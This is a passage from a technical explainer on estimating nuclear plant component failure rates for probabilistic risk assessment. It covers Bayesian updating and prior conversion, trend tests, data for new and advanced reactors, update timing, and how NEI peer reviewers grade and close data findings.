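Lin and Johnson attribute such gaps to data that lie near or beyond the ends of the prior, where small numerical errors have large effects. They ran 27 more cases with a prior mean of 10 failures per million hours, and the methods generally differed most when the data were far from the prior. In the most extreme cases, the binned method gave the same posterior mean for zero, one and two failures in a billion hours. The data lay below the lowest bin, so the posterior collapsed into that bin, a fault that DA-D4's check on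 bins should catch.

But conflict can't be the whole explanation. The usual test gives probabilities of roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three original cases, so none of those records is surprising under its prior. For the gas turbine, direct integration gives a posterior mean of about 0.0012, very close to the binned result. Most of the error comes from the conversion, which leaves a gamma prior with the weight of only 16 hours of experience. The data can therefore pass the consistency test and still produce an estimate nearly five times too low.

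Kasperek (2026), in *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization*, proposes a better conversion for the Leibstadt plant. It keeps the generic mean and replaces the lognormal with the gamma distribution that loses the least information, by a standard measure. The simplest version sets α to 2.71 / (ln EF)², where EF is the error factor. For the gas turbine, this version gives a posterior mean of 0.00086, and a refined version gives 0.0011.

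Kasperek tested the method on invented combinations of priors and records, after using the consistency test to remove absurd ones with a cutoff of 0.001, much more lenient than the usual 0.05. Where prior and record disagreed strongly, the new method tended to give lower failure rates than full numerical integration, though many of those cases would fail the test at the 0.05 cutoff. Applying the method to Leibstadt's whole component database lowered mean failure rates by 2.5 percent on average but raised the core damage frequency by 3.7 percent, probably because the rates of the most important components rose slightly. Individual rates changed much more, and one in twenty fell by over 60 percent. Part of the change came from a separate adjustment to the generic data.

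Lin and Johnson want every program to warn users when the prior and the data are incompatible. They found that CAFTA showed no graph of either one. RISKMAN plotted the prior and posterior, but both curves stopped at the last bin, which could hide an incompatibility. EPRI adds that CAFTA would accept a gamma prior with a count of demands, or a beta prior with hours, and return a physically meaningless number. An analyst can guard against these problems by repeating a few important updates in a second program or by hand.

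### Pooling and trend tests with few failures

An update also assumes that the plant's own data share one constant failure rate. EPRI summarises the tests for this assumption:

| Test | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Differences between groups or periods, including erratic ones | Needs a large total count |
| Laplace | A steady rise or fall in failures over time | Misses erratic changes |
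| Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney | A steady rise or fall in failures per demand | Also looks only for a steady trend |

The chi-squared test compares the failures in each group with the number expected if all groups had the same rate. It sums (observed − expected)² / expected. For the seven systems the total is 14.9, and a value above 12.6 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But the expected counts range from 0.4 to 2.7 failures per system, which is too few for the test to be reliable, so an exact calculation is safer. System 4 has 17 percent of the hours, and the chance that six or more of the ten failures would occur there is about 0.003, or 0.02 after multiplying by seven to allow for the seven systems.

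The Laplace test compares the average time of the failures with the midpoint of the data window. For n failures in a window of length T, the statistic is

U = (average failure time − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

and a value beyond about ±1.96 indicates a trend at the 5 percent level. Suppose a component fails at the end of years 1, 2 and 3 and then runs for seven years without trouble. The average failure time is 2 years, the midpoint is 5, and U is −1.8. Even this record does not show a statistically significant improvement.

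EPRI cites a real case of the same kind, from an NRC study of ruptured steam generator tubes. The industry had three ruptures from 1987 to 1993 and none from 1994 to 1997. The study found no statistical evidence of a decline, and calculated that a trend would become significant only if no rupture occurred until 2001. Even so, there were engineering reasons to believe ruptures had become less likely, including better inspections and better control of water chemistry.

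The consistency test has the same weakness. Suppose a plant tests one turbine-driven pump monthly for ten years, and the pump's prior is equivalent to 1.26 failures in about 236 demands. The consistency test would detect a disagreement only if the pump failed at least four times in those 120 demands. A pump that really failed five times as often as the industry average would have only about a 40 percent chance of reaching that threshold.

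An unusually reliable pump is even harder to identify. The plant would need about 2,300 starts without a failure, or some 190 years of monthly tests, before its record failed the statistical check for consistency with the prior. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the generic data fit the plant.

An analyst who checks 200 parameters for unexpectedly high failure counts at the 0.05 level can expect up to ten false alarms, though usually fewer because failure counts are whole numbers. But the probability of getting even one result as extreme as the relief valve's by chance in 200 checks is only about 2.5 percent.

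### Changing the data or the prior after seeing the result

An alarm prompts the analyst to look for mistakes, but the search can easily become one-sided. An analyst who examines only the failures that triggered the alarm will find reasons to exclude a few of them, but will miss any that the plant forgot to count. EPRI warns that justifications are easy to find in hindsight. It advises excluding sparse data only for a strong engineering reason, because each exclusion can change the estimate a great deal.

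Separating an outlier is also different from deleting it. If the analyst dropped system 4 from the pool and used the remaining systems' estimate for every system, the failure rate in the model would fall from 0.90 to 0.51 per 1,000 hours, even though system 4 would still be in the plant with an observed rate of 3 per 1,000 hours.

Some analysts keep an outlier in the group if only one failure makes it inconsistent, because they consider a single failure too uncertain to act on. That is reasonable for a group with a long record, but EPRI notes that for rare failures, the single failure may be the only information available.

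Adjusting the prior to fit the data causes a subtler problem, because the prior is then no longer independent of the data. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory found this problem in a set of proposed "weakly informed" priors for industry-wide failure probabilities, whose developers had used the posterior to modify the prior. The developers had also made an error in converting means and variances into beta distributions. The reviewers judged the resulting distributions deficient for use in risk assessments.

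The relief valve shows how this can hide a conflict. Suppose the analyst takes the first posterior, 5.35 failures in 3,809,760 hours, as a new prior and tests the same five failures against it. The probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. If the analyst updates with the same record again and repeats the test, the probability rises to 0.07 and the test no longer shows a conflict. The plant has no new data, and the result changed only because the prior now includes the same five failures twice.

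An analyst can legitimately change a prior after a check flags a mismatch, but needs to record a reason that doesn't come from the failure count, such as learning that the valves in the generic data work in cleaner steam. In one peer review that EPRI describes, a single failure had moved a posterior mean outside the prior's uncertainty bounds, and the plant's documents did not discuss whether the prior and the data were consistent. The reviewers concluded that the plant did not meet Category II. EPRI recommended carrying out the checks and then weighing the statistical evidence against the engineering explanation.

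## New designs, changed equipment and ageing data

An analyst can compare generic data with a plant's record only if the plant has a relevant one. A reactor that has not been built has no failures, demands or maintenance hours to count. A plant that has just replaced a pump may have a long record for the old pump but none for the new one. Even a good record goes out of date if nobody adds new data to it.

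### Reactors that nobody has built yet

A company can ask the NRC to certify a new reactor design before anyone has chosen a site, or apply for a combined licence to build at a particular site. Both applications must describe a PRA, but the ASME/ANS standard assumes a plant that has operated for years. NRC staff therefore went through the standard's requirements one by one and set out what they expected in interim guidance ISG-028, *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016). The guidance covers new designs that use ordinary water as coolant, as today's US power reactors do.

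These applicants generally need to meet only Category I, where DA-D1 already allows generic values for most parameters. The staff's positions on the data requirements, in tables that Sandia National Laboratories publishes, fall into five groups:

| Staff position | Requirements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | DA-C4, DA-C10 to DA-C13, DA-C16, DA-D8 | They apply only to an analyst who has plant records to work from |
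| Not feasible | DA-C2, DA-C3, DA-C5, DA-C6 | They call for plant data outright |
| Feasible with estimates | DA-C7 to DA-C9 | Design documents can indicate how many tests and standby hours to expect |
| Feasible with generic data | DA-C1, DA-C15, DA-D1, DA-D9 | They allow industry data, though some uses need a justification |
| No action needed | DA-D4 | There is no Bayesian update to check |

The first two groups differ less than their labels suggest. DA-C4 covers how to identify failures in maintenance records, so it does not apply to a plant that has no such records. DA-C6 requires the analyst to count the plant's demands, which is impossible before the plant exists. In both cases, the applicant uses generic data and documents the assumptions.

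The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that an earlier label, "cannot meet", implied that NRC staff expected nothing from the applicant. The staff disagreed in *Response to NEI Comments dated January 23, 2015 on DC/COL-ISG-028*, saying that an applicant who can't meet a requirement as written may still have to do something in its place, such as use generic information.

DA-C1 warns against using generic data for the time equipment spends out of service for tests, maintenance and repair, but the staff let applicants use such data if they justify the figures.

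Applicants also have to assume how much of the year the reactor will run. Assuming 100 percent gives the highest estimate of the risk at power, but it leaves no time for shutdowns, which have their own risks. The staff therefore don't allow applicants to use that assumption to estimate shutdown risk.

Some fixed thresholds stop working when a design is much safer than existing plants. The standard lets analysts omit certain initiating events that happen less than once in ten million years, which may be too generous for a design with a core damage frequency of once in five million years. The staff added a check that the combined frequency of all omitted internal events is below 5 percent of the core damage frequency from internal events. For this design the limit would be once in 100 million years, so a single omitted event with a frequency of once in 20 million years would exceed it.

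The staff also expanded the documentation requirements, DA-E1 and DA-E3. Applicants must record the limitations and extra uncertainty that come from not having a finished plant. The industry replied that uncertainty from a lack of data would be hard to quantify. The NRC agreed and said it didn't expect applicants to quantify it. It wanted a list of assumptions that later analysts could confirm or replace.

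Suppose an applicant assumes that a pump will be out of service for 40 hours a year, and the plant later records 80. The analyst knows which figure to change if the assumption is on the list, but if it appears only in a spreadsheet, the model may keep using 40 hours for years.

This leniency applies only to the application. The NRC says that companies that already hold a licence, or that want to use the PRA for other purposes, shouldn't rely on ISG-028. They have to follow the rules for those uses, including the ordinary data requirements.

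### Borrowing from similar equipment

A new light-water plant will contain many familiar pumps, valves and breakers, so generic data should cover most of it. Under DA-D2, an analyst who has neither a generic estimate nor plant data for a parameter may use data for the most similar equipment available, adjusted for any differences, or rely on expert judgement and document the reasons for the value chosen. The NRC staff had no objection to DA-D2 for unbuilt plants because it doesn't depend on plant records.

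The analyst has to decide how much weight the borrowed data deserve. Suppose the closest match to a new valve has failed 4 times in 2,000 demands, a rate of 0.002. The new valve will run hotter, and engineers guess that it will fail twice as often, so the estimate becomes 0.004. The analyst could give this estimate the weight of 4 failures in 1,000 demands, or treat it as much weaker evidence, worth half a failure in 125 demands. The choice starts to matter when the first real data arrive:

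| Weight of the borrowed estimate | Before any plant data | After 2 failures in 50 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 1,000 demands | 0.004 | 0.0057 |
| 0.5 failures in 125 demands | 0.004 | 0.0143 |

The lighter weight seems right here. The four failures happened to a different valve, and the doubling was a guess, so the plant's own experience should be able to change the estimate quickly. EPRI notes that analysts sometimes use the constrained noninformative prior for this purpose.

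Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026), in *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, describe two earlier attempts to borrow data systematically. Saignes, working on a French gas-cooled fast reactor, took failure rates for identical and similar components from 14 databases and corrected them with error factors. For completely new components, Saignes set "challenging" target values. Grabaskas and colleagues later graded data for the PRISM sodium-cooled reactor as having full, partial or no relevance, and tried the method on five failure modes of a heat exchanger.

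Unlike borrowed data, a target value is a failure rate that the designer hopes the component will achieve, and nobody has yet shown that it can. A target can be a sensible placeholder at the design stage, but the analyst should list it as an assumption and replace it once there are test results.

### Reactors with no comparable fleet

Borrowing failure data is harder for reactors that use a coolant other than water. Vaddi and Yigitoglu cite an international list of 68 such designs: 23 gas-cooled reactors, 15 molten salt reactors, 13 cooled by sodium, 12 by a lead-bismuth alloy, and 5 others. Data for one type may not fit another. For instance, molten salt can freeze inside a pipe, while sodium aerosols can settle on valve stems. The United States has never had a commercial-scale fleet of any of these types, and most of the evidence comes from test reactors that ran decades ago.

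These reactors have a separate standard, ASME/ANS's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard for Advanced Non-Light Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). It replaced a 2013 trial version that developers had used on several designs, including a gas-cooled reactor in China. Under the standard, analysts estimate how often accidents would cause radiation doses, health effects and other harm. The standard doesn't use core damage frequency, because it doesn't apply to many of the designs. In some molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid in normal operation.

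The data requirements resemble those for light-water reactors but give the analyst more freedom over sources. As Vaddi and Yigitoglu summarise them:

- DA-C1 and DA-C2 allow any relevant data and experience from other facilities, with a justification.
- DA-C25 lets the analyst reuse a generic estimate in a different operating state, such as shutdown, only after confirming that it is relevant there.
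- Significant events need a mean and a probability distribution, while other events need a point estimate and a range.
- The analyst must update the estimates with the plant's own data as they become available.

The standard does not explain how to confirm relevance under DA-C25. That leaves the most difficult judgement to the analyst and the reviewers.

The NRC endorsed the standard on a trial basis in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.247. The guide recognises design-specific data as a third kind of evidence, alongside generic and plant-specific data. This should help a company that builds several identical reactors, because the first one could supply data for the rest.

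The staff changed only one data requirement, DA-C20, which covers repair. They had made the same change to DA-C15 for light-water plants. They had no objection to the rest, including the rules on using data from other facilities.

The trial period ended in May 2024, but the NRC still didn't have enough experience to settle the remaining technical issues. In August 2026 it reissued the guide for trial use, with minimal changes, as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). It took comments until 19 October, and a three-year trial follows. The staff want to keep testing the guide on real applications and may still revise their positions, so developers of non-light water reactors will be working with provisional data rules until about the end of the decade.

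#### A database from a 1960s test reactor

Oak Ridge National Laboratory is building a reliability database called MOSARD from the records of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran from 1965 to 1969. Researchers read maintenance and performance reports and sort the incidents by component, type of failure and contributing factors.

One small reactor can't provide much data. Suppose one of its pumps had run for 20,000 hours without failing. Because that record is so short, the Jeffreys prior would give a rate of 25 failures per million hours, more than five times the generic rate for the circulating water pump in EPRI's example. Vaddi and Yigitoglu, of Oak Ridge, accept that the small sample limits what anyone can say about the uncertainty of MOSARD's failure rates.

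They propose 12 characteristics for judging such sources, including the purpose of the data, the age of the records, the operating conditions and the number of components. For example, old reports often use "failure" for a partial loss of performance, which a risk model might not count. MOSARD also contains export-controlled information, and such restrictions can make a PRA harder to review.

The last characteristic is how well the data carry over to another reactor. Vaddi and Yigitoglu measure it with a weighted average of similarity scores:

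S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each w is a weight. For a yes-or-no feature, such as having the same coolant, s is 1 or 0. For a numerical feature, s is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two systems to a chosen range. Their example compares Hermes, Kairos Power's salt-cooled reactor, with two sources, MOSARD and a salt test loop at the University of New Mexico.

| Feature | MOSARD | New Mexico loop |
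|---|---|---|
| Same coolant | 1 | 1 |
| Similar control of the salt's chemistry | 1 | 0 |
| Operating temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The midpoint of MOSARD's temperature range is 650°C, and Hermes's is 700°C. The difference is 50 degrees and Hermes's range spans 100, so the score is 1 − 50/100, or 0.5.

The result depends heavily on which features and weights the analyst chooses. With different weights, MOSARD's score ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, and the loop's from 0.3 to 0.7. The example also leaves out materials, radiation and age. If age were a fourth feature with equal weight, and MOSARD's 1960s records scored 0 on it while the loop's 2017–19 records scored 1, both sources would score 0.63 overall. Vaddi and Yigitoglu intend the scores only to help analysts choose sources, and warn against using them to correct failure rates.

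The New Mexico loop also shows that a source can be useful without providing a failure rate. It leaked salt three times, because of an undersized gasket, a loose fitting and a mistake in loading the salt. Real-time data collection lasted only a few hours, so dividing leaks by hours would give an unrealistically high rate. But an analyst can use the leaks to check that the model includes gasket and fitting failures.

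### When a plant changes its equipment

DA-D8 applies to operating plants whose past no longer matches their present. The analyst can keep old data for as long as they still represent current performance. If a change in the design or in operating practice means they no longer do, the analyst must limit their use, in one of two ways:

- If generic estimates exist for the new equipment or practice, the analyst goes back to the generic value and, for significant events, updates it with plant data collected since the change.
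- If the change is so unusual that there is no generic estimate, and there is little experience since, the analyst works out how the change would have affected the old record and decides how much of it to keep.

Suppose a turbine-driven pump fails to start 4 times in 240 demands. The plant replaces it, and the new pump starts 24 times in a row. The generic prior carries the same weight as 1.26 failures in about 236 demands.

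| Treatment | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record | (1.26 + 4) / (236 + 264) | 0.0105 |
| Restart from the generic value | 1.26 / (236 + 24) | 0.0048 |

The second treatment is right for a completely new pump. Analysts can learn little about the new pump from the old one's failures, unless those failures came from something the plant didn't replace, such as poor maintenance or water in the steam line.

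Partial replacements are harder. Suppose the plant keeps the pump and replaces only its governor, which controls the turbine's speed, because the governor caused three of the four failures. It is better to estimate the governor separately, starting from a generic value, and keep the old record for the rest of the pump. Deleting the three governor failures and keeping everything else would give an estimate of (1.26 + 1) / 500, or 0.0045, which is lower than for a brand-new pump. This is wrong because the denominator includes 264 demands, as if the new governor had gone through all of them without a failure, but it has had only 24.

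Owners usually replace equipment that has performed badly, so restarting the estimate will tend to lower the calculated risk. This is often fair, since the replacement was meant to help. But some of the failures that led to the replacement were probably bad luck, and the failure rate might have fallen without it. So an analyst should be able to explain how the change removes the cause of the failures.

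The rule also applies when the old data understate the probability of failure. Suppose a pump fails to start in two of 1,000 monthly tests, and the plant then switches to quarterly tests. If all these failures develop while the pump is on standby, its average failure probability will triple, from the 0.002 in the monthly record to 0.006.

In this case the analyst can keep the old record by using a different probability model. Under the standby model, a failure probability of 0.002 with tests every 730 hours corresponds to 5.5 failures per million standby hours, and the same rate gives a probability of 0.006 with tests every 2,190 hours. The record still represents the pump if the analyst is right about when the failures develop.

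### How often to update

Risk estimates become outdated for three main reasons, according to the NRC. New operating data can change the estimated reliability of equipment, the plant can change, and analysts can develop better methods. The standard therefore requires the owner to have a process for monitoring the PRA's inputs and collecting new information.

The owner must also consider the combined effect of changes that are not yet in the model. If a change would affect a decision, the NRC expects the owner either to add it to the model first or to account for it in the application. For example, an owner who asks for more time to repair a diesel generator can't ignore last month's diesel failures just because the next model update is two years away.

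Two federal rules set time limits:

- *Combined-licence holders* must upgrade their PRA every four years until the plant closes for good. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events and operating modes in the standards that the NRC had endorsed a year earlier. By the time a holder applies to renew its licence, the PRA must cover all of them, whether or not an endorsed standard does.
- *Owners who sort equipment by its importance to safety*, under a rule called 10 CFR 50.69, must review plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the PRA as appropriate. Plants usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, so this means every three or four years.

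The four-year rule doesn't apply to plants with the older type of operating licence. When their owners use a PRA to support a request to the NRC, they still have to show that it represents the current plant.

#### Maintenance or upgrade

Analysts use "upgrade" in a narrower sense than the four-year rule seems to. In the 2009 standard, *PRA maintenance* means revising the model to reflect changes in the plant, its procedures or its performance data. A *PRA upgrade* introduces a new method, or a significant change in scope or capability that affects the most important accident sequences. Unlike maintenance, an upgrade requires a new peer review.

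Adding three more years of failures and demands to an existing Bayesian update is maintenance, even if some estimates double. The 2009 definition gives new methods for updating data and new treatments of common-cause failure as examples of possible upgrades, so a change of method can need a review even if the estimates barely change.

This is because reviewers have already examined the old method, and the analyst is only using new data in it. In its 2020 guide, the NRC adopted newer definitions from a group of reactor owners, along with the group's process for deciding which kind of change an analyst has made. Under these definitions, using a familiar method in a different context is also an upgrade.

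#### When an update is worth the work

Between the deadlines, the analyst can estimate how much an update would change before doing it. Suppose the prior has the weight of α failures, and the new experience is a fraction f of the experience behind it. After x new failures,

new mean / old mean = (α + x) / (α × (1 + f)).

With no failures, α cancels out and the ratio is 1 / (1 + f). When f is 0.05, the ratio is 1/1.05, or 0.952, which is the source of EPRI's 4.8 percent figure. With one failure, the ratio depends on α. The next table applies the formula to two priors from EPRI's examples and two from Ma and colleagues' industry tables.

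| Component and failure mode | α | New experience equal to 5% of the prior | Change with no failures | Change with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start | 23.8 | 536 demands | −4.8% | −0.8% |
| Circulating water pump fails while running | 1.655 | 18,245 hours | −4.8% | +53% |
| Turbine-driven pump fails to start | 1.26 | 12 demands | −4.8% | +71% |
| Relief valve opens on its own | 0.35 | 144,831 hours | −4.8% | +267% |

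A failure of the relief valve would nearly quadruple its estimate, so the analyst should update it straight away. The diesel's update could wait even after a failure, because one failure raises the mean only if f is less than 1/α, which is 4.2 percent for the diesel.

The time needed to reach 5 percent also varies widely. The turbine-driven pump takes one year of monthly tests, while a single diesel would take about 45 years. Updating every component on the same schedule would therefore waste effort on some and neglect others.

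The analyst has to apply the test to all the experience since the last update, because each failure-free year on its own could look too small to matter.

A large change in one estimate may have little effect on the total risk. For a single basic event, the fractional change in core damage frequency is the event's FV times the fractional change in its probability. At the two-pump plant, pump A's failure to start has an FV of 0.032, so raising its probability by half would raise the core damage frequency by only 1.6 percent.

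But both pumps share that estimate, and the model also uses it to calculate the chance that a common cause disables both. Changing all of these together raises the core damage frequency by 19 percent. An analyst can find this reliably only by putting the new estimate into the model and recalculating.

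## How peer reviewers check the data choices

Putting a new estimate into the model shows an owner how much the estimate matters, but not whether the analyst had good grounds for it. The standard leaves that judgement to a peer review. Reviewers follow a Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) guide, NEI 17-07, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS PRA Standard*. The NRC has endorsed all of Revision 2, dated August 2019.

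A December 2018 draft of the guide sets out each step of a review, and NRC staff added more than 70 comments in its margins. The draft predates the endorsed revision, so some details may have changed. The comments are informal, often blunt, and not the agency's official position.

### Who may serve on the team

Suppose the owner of the two-pump plant has finished its model and asks an organiser, such as an owners' group, to arrange a full review. Under the draft, a full review needs a team of five to eight people. The leader should have at least ten years of experience in nuclear PRA. The others should have at least five years with nuclear plants or nuclear PRA, and at least three in PRA generally or in the subject they will review.

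The NRC also expects reviewers to have done the kind of analysis they are checking, not just reviewed it. A reviewer who checks the pumps' failure rates, for example, should have estimated failure rates for another plant.

The NRC's independence rule bars peer reviewers from reviewing any part of the PRA that they worked on or supervised, or any area in which their current immediate supervisor did or supervised the analysis. The analyst who counted the two-pump plant's failures can't review the count, and neither can someone who now reports directly to that analyst.

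The draft allows many people to serve as reviewers. An owner with several plants can use staff from its other sites, as long as they had no part in this PRA. A contractor doing other work for the owner can also serve. Someone who worked on one part of the PRA may review another part if the owner agrees and the report discloses it. The owner sees the reviewers' résumés in advance and approves every member of the team.

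NEI's reason is that it is hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and expert enough. That is plausible, because few people have built a nuclear PRA and most of them work for plant owners or their contractors. The shortage is probably worse for reactors that use a coolant other than water, which NEI covers in a separate guide, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020).

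### What the reviewers look at

The owner first assesses its own PRA. For each supporting requirement, it states which Capability Category it believes it has met, why, and where the evidence is. The reviewers use this to find their way through the documents, but they judge the PRA themselves and can ask for anything else they need. Under the draft, they spend about a week preparing and another week at the site.

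During the site visit, small groups of reviewers each take a few subjects. They read the procedures, question the plant's analysts and examine some of the work closely. They can also ask the owner to rerun the model with a different assumption. The NRC also wants them to compare the results with what they know of PRAs for similar plants. This comparison should catch a gross error, such as a failure rate fifty times the usual one.

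The team can't check every number in a week. The draft describes peer review as "a sampling process, not an exhaustive quality assurance process". NRC staff objected several times that readers could take this to mean reviewers may skip whole requirements. NEI replied that it couldn't edit one of the disputed passages because it was quoted directly from the standard.

The NRC had already tried to fix the problem when it endorsed the standard. The standard only suggested topics for reviewers to cover, so the staff changed the text to require a set of topics for each part of the PRA. Reviewers can still decide how deeply to examine each topic. The draft now says that in a full review, the team either reviews each supporting requirement or documents that the requirement does not apply.

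So the team should look at every requirement but only a sample of the estimates. Suppose 60 of the plant's basic events are significant, and the reviewers check 10 of their estimates at random. If the analyst left the plant's record out of 20 estimates, the reviewers have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of those. If the analyst left it out of only 3, the chance falls to 43 percent. Reviewers can do better by choosing the estimates that affect the risk most, but sampling will always be better at finding a widespread problem than a single mistake.

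### When a requirement counts as met

The team gives each supporting requirement a Capability Category or marks it "not met".

Under the NRC's rule, an analysis fails a requirement for a systematic omission but not for isolated mistakes. The NRC's example of a systematic omission is an analysis that never defines component boundaries. If the two-pump plant's analyst had defined the boundaries of 58 types of component and forgotten two, the analysis would still meet the requirement.

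Under the draft, reviewers should mark a requirement "not met" only if most of the evidence points that way. In its example, an earthquake analysis covers all the equipment except one item the analyst overlooked. The reviewers should write a finding about the missing item, but they can still rate the requirement Category II.

Another example in the draft seems to conflict with that one. In it, an analyst models every significant fire in detail except one, and assumes the worst damage for that fire. The draft says the reviewers would probably award only Category I, even though all the other significant fires meet Category II.

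The two examples are compatible if the draft is distinguishing slips from deliberate choices. The first analyst forgot an item, while the second decided to treat a significant fire less thoroughly than Category II requires. By the same reasoning, forgetting to update the data for one significant pump would be a slip, but deciding to keep its generic value would fail to meet Category II. The draft does not explain the distinction, so another team could reasonably read the examples differently.

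Reviewers also need to ask what caused an omission, because a systematic fault may affect only a few estimates. Suppose the plant's procedure tells analysts to skip the update for any component with no failures, and only four of the 60 significant components have none. The procedure would cause the same omission whenever a component had no failures, and future updates might include more such components. Reviewers could miss this if they assumed the four omissions were oversights.

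The team has to reach consensus on each grade, but the draft says in one place that this takes a majority and in another that it takes everyone. Reviewers who disagree can have their views recorded in the report, but not as a finding, and the draft calls such disagreement highly undesirable for the owner. One NRC comment argues that if the team can't reach consensus, the disagreement should count as some kind of finding. That seems right, because it is useful for anyone who has to rely on a failure rate to know that experts disagree about it.

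### How reviewers write findings

Reviewers record each problem as a numbered observation. A *finding* is a problem that the owner must address for the PRA to be technically adequate. A *suggestion* is an improvement that should have no appreciable effect on the results. Reviewers can also record practices worth copying at other plants. The draft has a separate label for methods that the team could not review.

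Suppose the two-pump plant's procedure calls for a Bayesian update only after a component has failed twice. The pumps have one failure to start in 90 demands, so the analyst kept the generic value of 0.002. With the fields in the draft's sample form, the finding might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | DA-D1-01 |
| Observation | The pumps' probability of failure to start is generic, although the event is significant and the plant has data. The procedure allows an update only after two failures. |
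| Level | Finding |
| Basis | Category II of DA-D1 requires plant-specific evidence for significant events |
| Possible resolution | Update all significant events and remove the two-failure condition |

The team would probably grade DA-D1 at Category I rather than "not met", since Category I allows generic values for ordinary equipment. The finding covers the procedure as well as the pumps because updating only the pumps' failure data would leave the same gap wherever else the procedure applied.

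The draft lets an owner ask for a review against Category I only. Reviewers then don't have to write a finding when a requirement is met only at that level. NRC staff objected strongly, because they normally expect Category II and use the findings to see where a PRA falls short. According to their comment, this practice in fire reviews had already forced them to ask owners for a list of every requirement that was unmet or met only at Category I.

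#### Data findings from real reviews

EPRI has collected findings on data analysis from reviews at several plants. They include the skipped updates for components with no failures and the unexplained posterior mean outside the prior's bounds. A third plant gave no basis for its uncertainty distributions.

The skipped updates almost certainly left some failure rates too high, and the owner could work out by how much. The posterior mean outside the prior's bounds might have been correct, since the plant's equipment could really have been worse than average, but no one had investigated whether it was. At the third plant the distributions might also have been reasonable, but neither the reviewers nor a later analyst could tell.

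Reviewers also found missing steps, undocumented explanations and mismatched definitions in earlier stages of the work. For example, one plant had documented its component boundaries but not its failure modes, and another had counted only scheduled tests as demands. A reviewer can see these faults by comparing a document with the standard. It is much harder to notice that an analyst misclassified one of the plant's three pump failures, because the reviewer would have to go back to the maintenance record.

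### How an owner closes a finding

The owner may comment once on the team's draft report. Under the draft guide, reviewers should keep a finding even if the owner promises to fix the problem, since their job is to judge the PRA as it was during the review. They may accept quick corrections of minor errors before the report is final. In a comment, the NRC warned that a similar allowance in the later process for closing findings had grown from filling in missing table entries to more open-ended work that reviewers might never check.

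The standard does not require the owner to close peer review findings before using the PRA. But the NRC expects the owner to consider how each open finding affects each new application and to document the conclusion. An owner who plans many applications will usually find it easier to close the findings once.

Under the draft, the owner can do this in three ways: by commissioning a new peer review of the affected parts, asking the NRC to review the corrections, or bringing in an independent team to assess them. The team's members must be as qualified and independent as peer reviewers, and may include people from the original review. Each finding normally needs two qualified reviewers, but one is enough if the finding concerns a single supporting requirement.

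At least two weeks before the visit, the owner sends the team the exact wording of each finding and an explanation of how it resolved the problem. The owner also states whether each correction was maintenance or an upgrade. At the two-pump plant, applying the existing Bayesian method to more components would be maintenance, so the independent team could close DA-D1-01 itself. If the owner had switched to a new method, the change would need its own peer review. The NRC wants that review to cover all applicable requirements under the same high-level requirement, so a review prompted by a finding on DA-D1 would also cover the other applicable requirements in DA-D.

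The independent team can leave a finding open if the correction is incomplete, but it doesn't write new findings. If it notices another problem, it tells the owner, who is supposed to follow it up through the normal process for maintaining the PRA. This keeps the work small, but it can also keep a new problem off the list the NRC sees.

The rules are stricter for a new method. If it has any open findings, the owner may not use it in a PRA that supports a licensing request unless the NRC reviews the method. The peer reviewers must also examine the supporting evidence in detail rather than sample it. A new way of converting lognormal priors, like the one Kasperek proposed for Leibstadt, might well count as a new method at a US plant.

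#### Weak and strong answers

Before the NRC endorsed the independent process, it often had to judge owners' written answers to findings. NRC comments on a paper about closing findings list several recurring faults. Some owners did not fully describe the finding, some only said they disagreed with the reviewers, and others did not address every part of the problem or check how far it extended.

In the two data cases from Fong and Pfefferkorn, the NRC staff looked for evidence behind the owners' claims. They rejected one owner's claim that updating its old generic data would make a negligible difference, because the owner had not shown its calculation. They accepted another owner's explanation for not listing its significant basic events, because that owner could point to existing files.

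### What an unmet requirement costs

An owner can still use a PRA that fails a requirement, but has to tell the NRC about the unmet requirement and justify it for the application. The NRC wants the justification to be a sensitivity study showing that the accident sequences and contributors that matter to the decision stay the same, or at least do not get worse.

The answer depends on the application, as two requests from the two-pump plant show. The first is to keep one of its two identical valves out of service for two weeks, and the second is to keep pump A out of service for 20 hours. The invented limit for approval is again one extra chance in a million of core damage.

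The owner has not yet resolved DA-D1-01, so the model still uses the generic value for the pumps' failure to start. The study replaces it with the two results from combining the plant's record with the wider priors. One prior assumed that failure rates vary between plants by 71 percent of the mean, and the other assumed 141 percent.

| Pumps' probability of failure to start | Extra risk from the valve request, per million | Extra risk from the pump request, per million |
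|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 (generic value) | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.0028 (update, 71% prior) | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 0.0044 (update, 141% prior) | 0.38 | 1.24 |

The pumps play no part in the scenarios that depend on the valves, so the valve request passes whatever the pumps' failure rate is. A short table like this one should be enough to justify leaving the requirement unmet for that request. The study fails for the pump request because one of the plausible failure rates would change the decision. The owner then has to do the update properly and defend its choice of prior.

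Studying one problem at a time can miss a combined effect. If the plant also had an open finding about the valves' data, the owner could show that neither finding alone changes the total risk much, even though the two together might. The NRC therefore wants owners to vary key assumptions in logical combinations as well as individually.

### Criticisms of peer review

The analyses in the last two rows of the table could both meet Category II of DA-D1. Each uses the plant's record, a Bayesian update and a prior that allows for differences between plants, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the pump request is acceptable. A peer reviewer could approve either one, because the standard mostly leaves the method to the analyst.

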